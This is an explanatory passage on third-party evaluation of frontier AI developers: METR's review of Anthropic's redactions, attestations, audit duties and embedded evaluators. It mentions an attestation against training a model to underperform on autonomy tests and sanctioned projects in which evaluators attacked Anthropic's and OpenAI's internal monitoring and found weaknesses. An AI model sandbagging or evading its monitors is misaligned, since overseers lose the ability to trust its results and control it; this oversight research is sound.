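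Readers can learn from a redaction statement what kind of information is missing and whether it affected the reviewer's verdict. In October 2025, METR confirmed that the public report marked every redaction in place and that the stated reasons for them were accurate. In March, it examined five redactions. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property, but METR found that one of those four contained commercially sensitive information and no intellectual property. METR also thought Anthropic could publish some of the information in another redacted passage with little downside. The redacted text did not have a large influence on METR's conclusions.

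Redaction statements cover only text that the developer wrote and then removed. The section on automated research had no specific redactions for METR to review, yet it relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and the staff survey, which the public couldn't see. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. A developer could therefore have a perfect record on redactions because it never put the sensitive evidence in the report.

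Attestations are the third partial remedy. A company executive could sign a statement such as "we did not train this model to perform worse on tests of autonomous research". This is still process evidence, but unlike "we take safety seriously", it is specific enough for an employee or a later investigation to contradict. METR asked Anthropic to make its checklist answers available to Anthropic's own employees, who were most likely to notice a mistake. If the company published at least which assumptions it had confirmed, outsiders could hold it to them as well.

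### Audit duties and embedded evaluators

Rules on evaluation often do not address these matters. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 governance frameworks, including laws, voluntary standards and company policies. Only eight required or recommended reporting on the integrity of the process, and only two on the evaluators' access and resources. METR staff have since contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

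Reviewers should ask the same questions about the audits required by Illinois SB 315. A duty to audit doesn't in itself require anyone to measure what a model can do. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety policy by reading minutes, test plans and sign-offs, and the company could pass even if that policy called for weak tests with tiny token budgets. To support a capability claim, the auditor would have to run a new test, or at least check the raw results against a threshold the company had set beforehand.

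Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged in 2026 to embed outside evaluators. An embedded evaluator could avoid several of METR's problems by interviewing more than one employee, inspecting records directly, and seeing models before release. But a promise of access is still process evidence, and it will lead to measurements only if the evaluators can choose their own tests, get enough computing time to run them, and publish results the company dislikes.

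Two shorter projects suggest what such access can produce. According to METR's list of updates, a staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Another METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent three weeks doing the same with OpenAI's monitoring and also found new weaknesses. In both cases the evaluators were allowed to attack the systems, so they could find faults the companies had missed.
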